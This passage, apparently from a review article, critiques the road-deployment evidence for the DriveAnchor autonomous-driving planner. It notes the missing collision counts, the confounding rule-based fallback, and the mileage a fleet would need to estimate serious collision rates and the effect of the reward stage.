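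Of these studies, *DriveAnchor* comes closest to providing evidence from real roads. Yan and colleagues report that the system runs on thousands of autonomous vehicles in dozens of cities and has covered millions of kilometres, 99% of them autonomously. They don't report the number of collisions. The 99% figure reflects how often a person or another system took over, so it doesn't show how safely the vehicles drove on their own. The vehicles also use a rule-based selector, and the production version can fall back on a rule-based planner, so a good safety record alone would not be evidence that the reward stage makes driving safer.

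A fleet of this size could provide a meaningful estimate of the serious collision rate. Showing with 95% confidence that serious collisions occur less than once per million kilometres takes about 3 million kilometres of driving without one. Measuring alignment's effect would take more driving, because the company would have to run the planner with and without the reward stage, on similar roads and with the same selector, and compare two very small collision rates.
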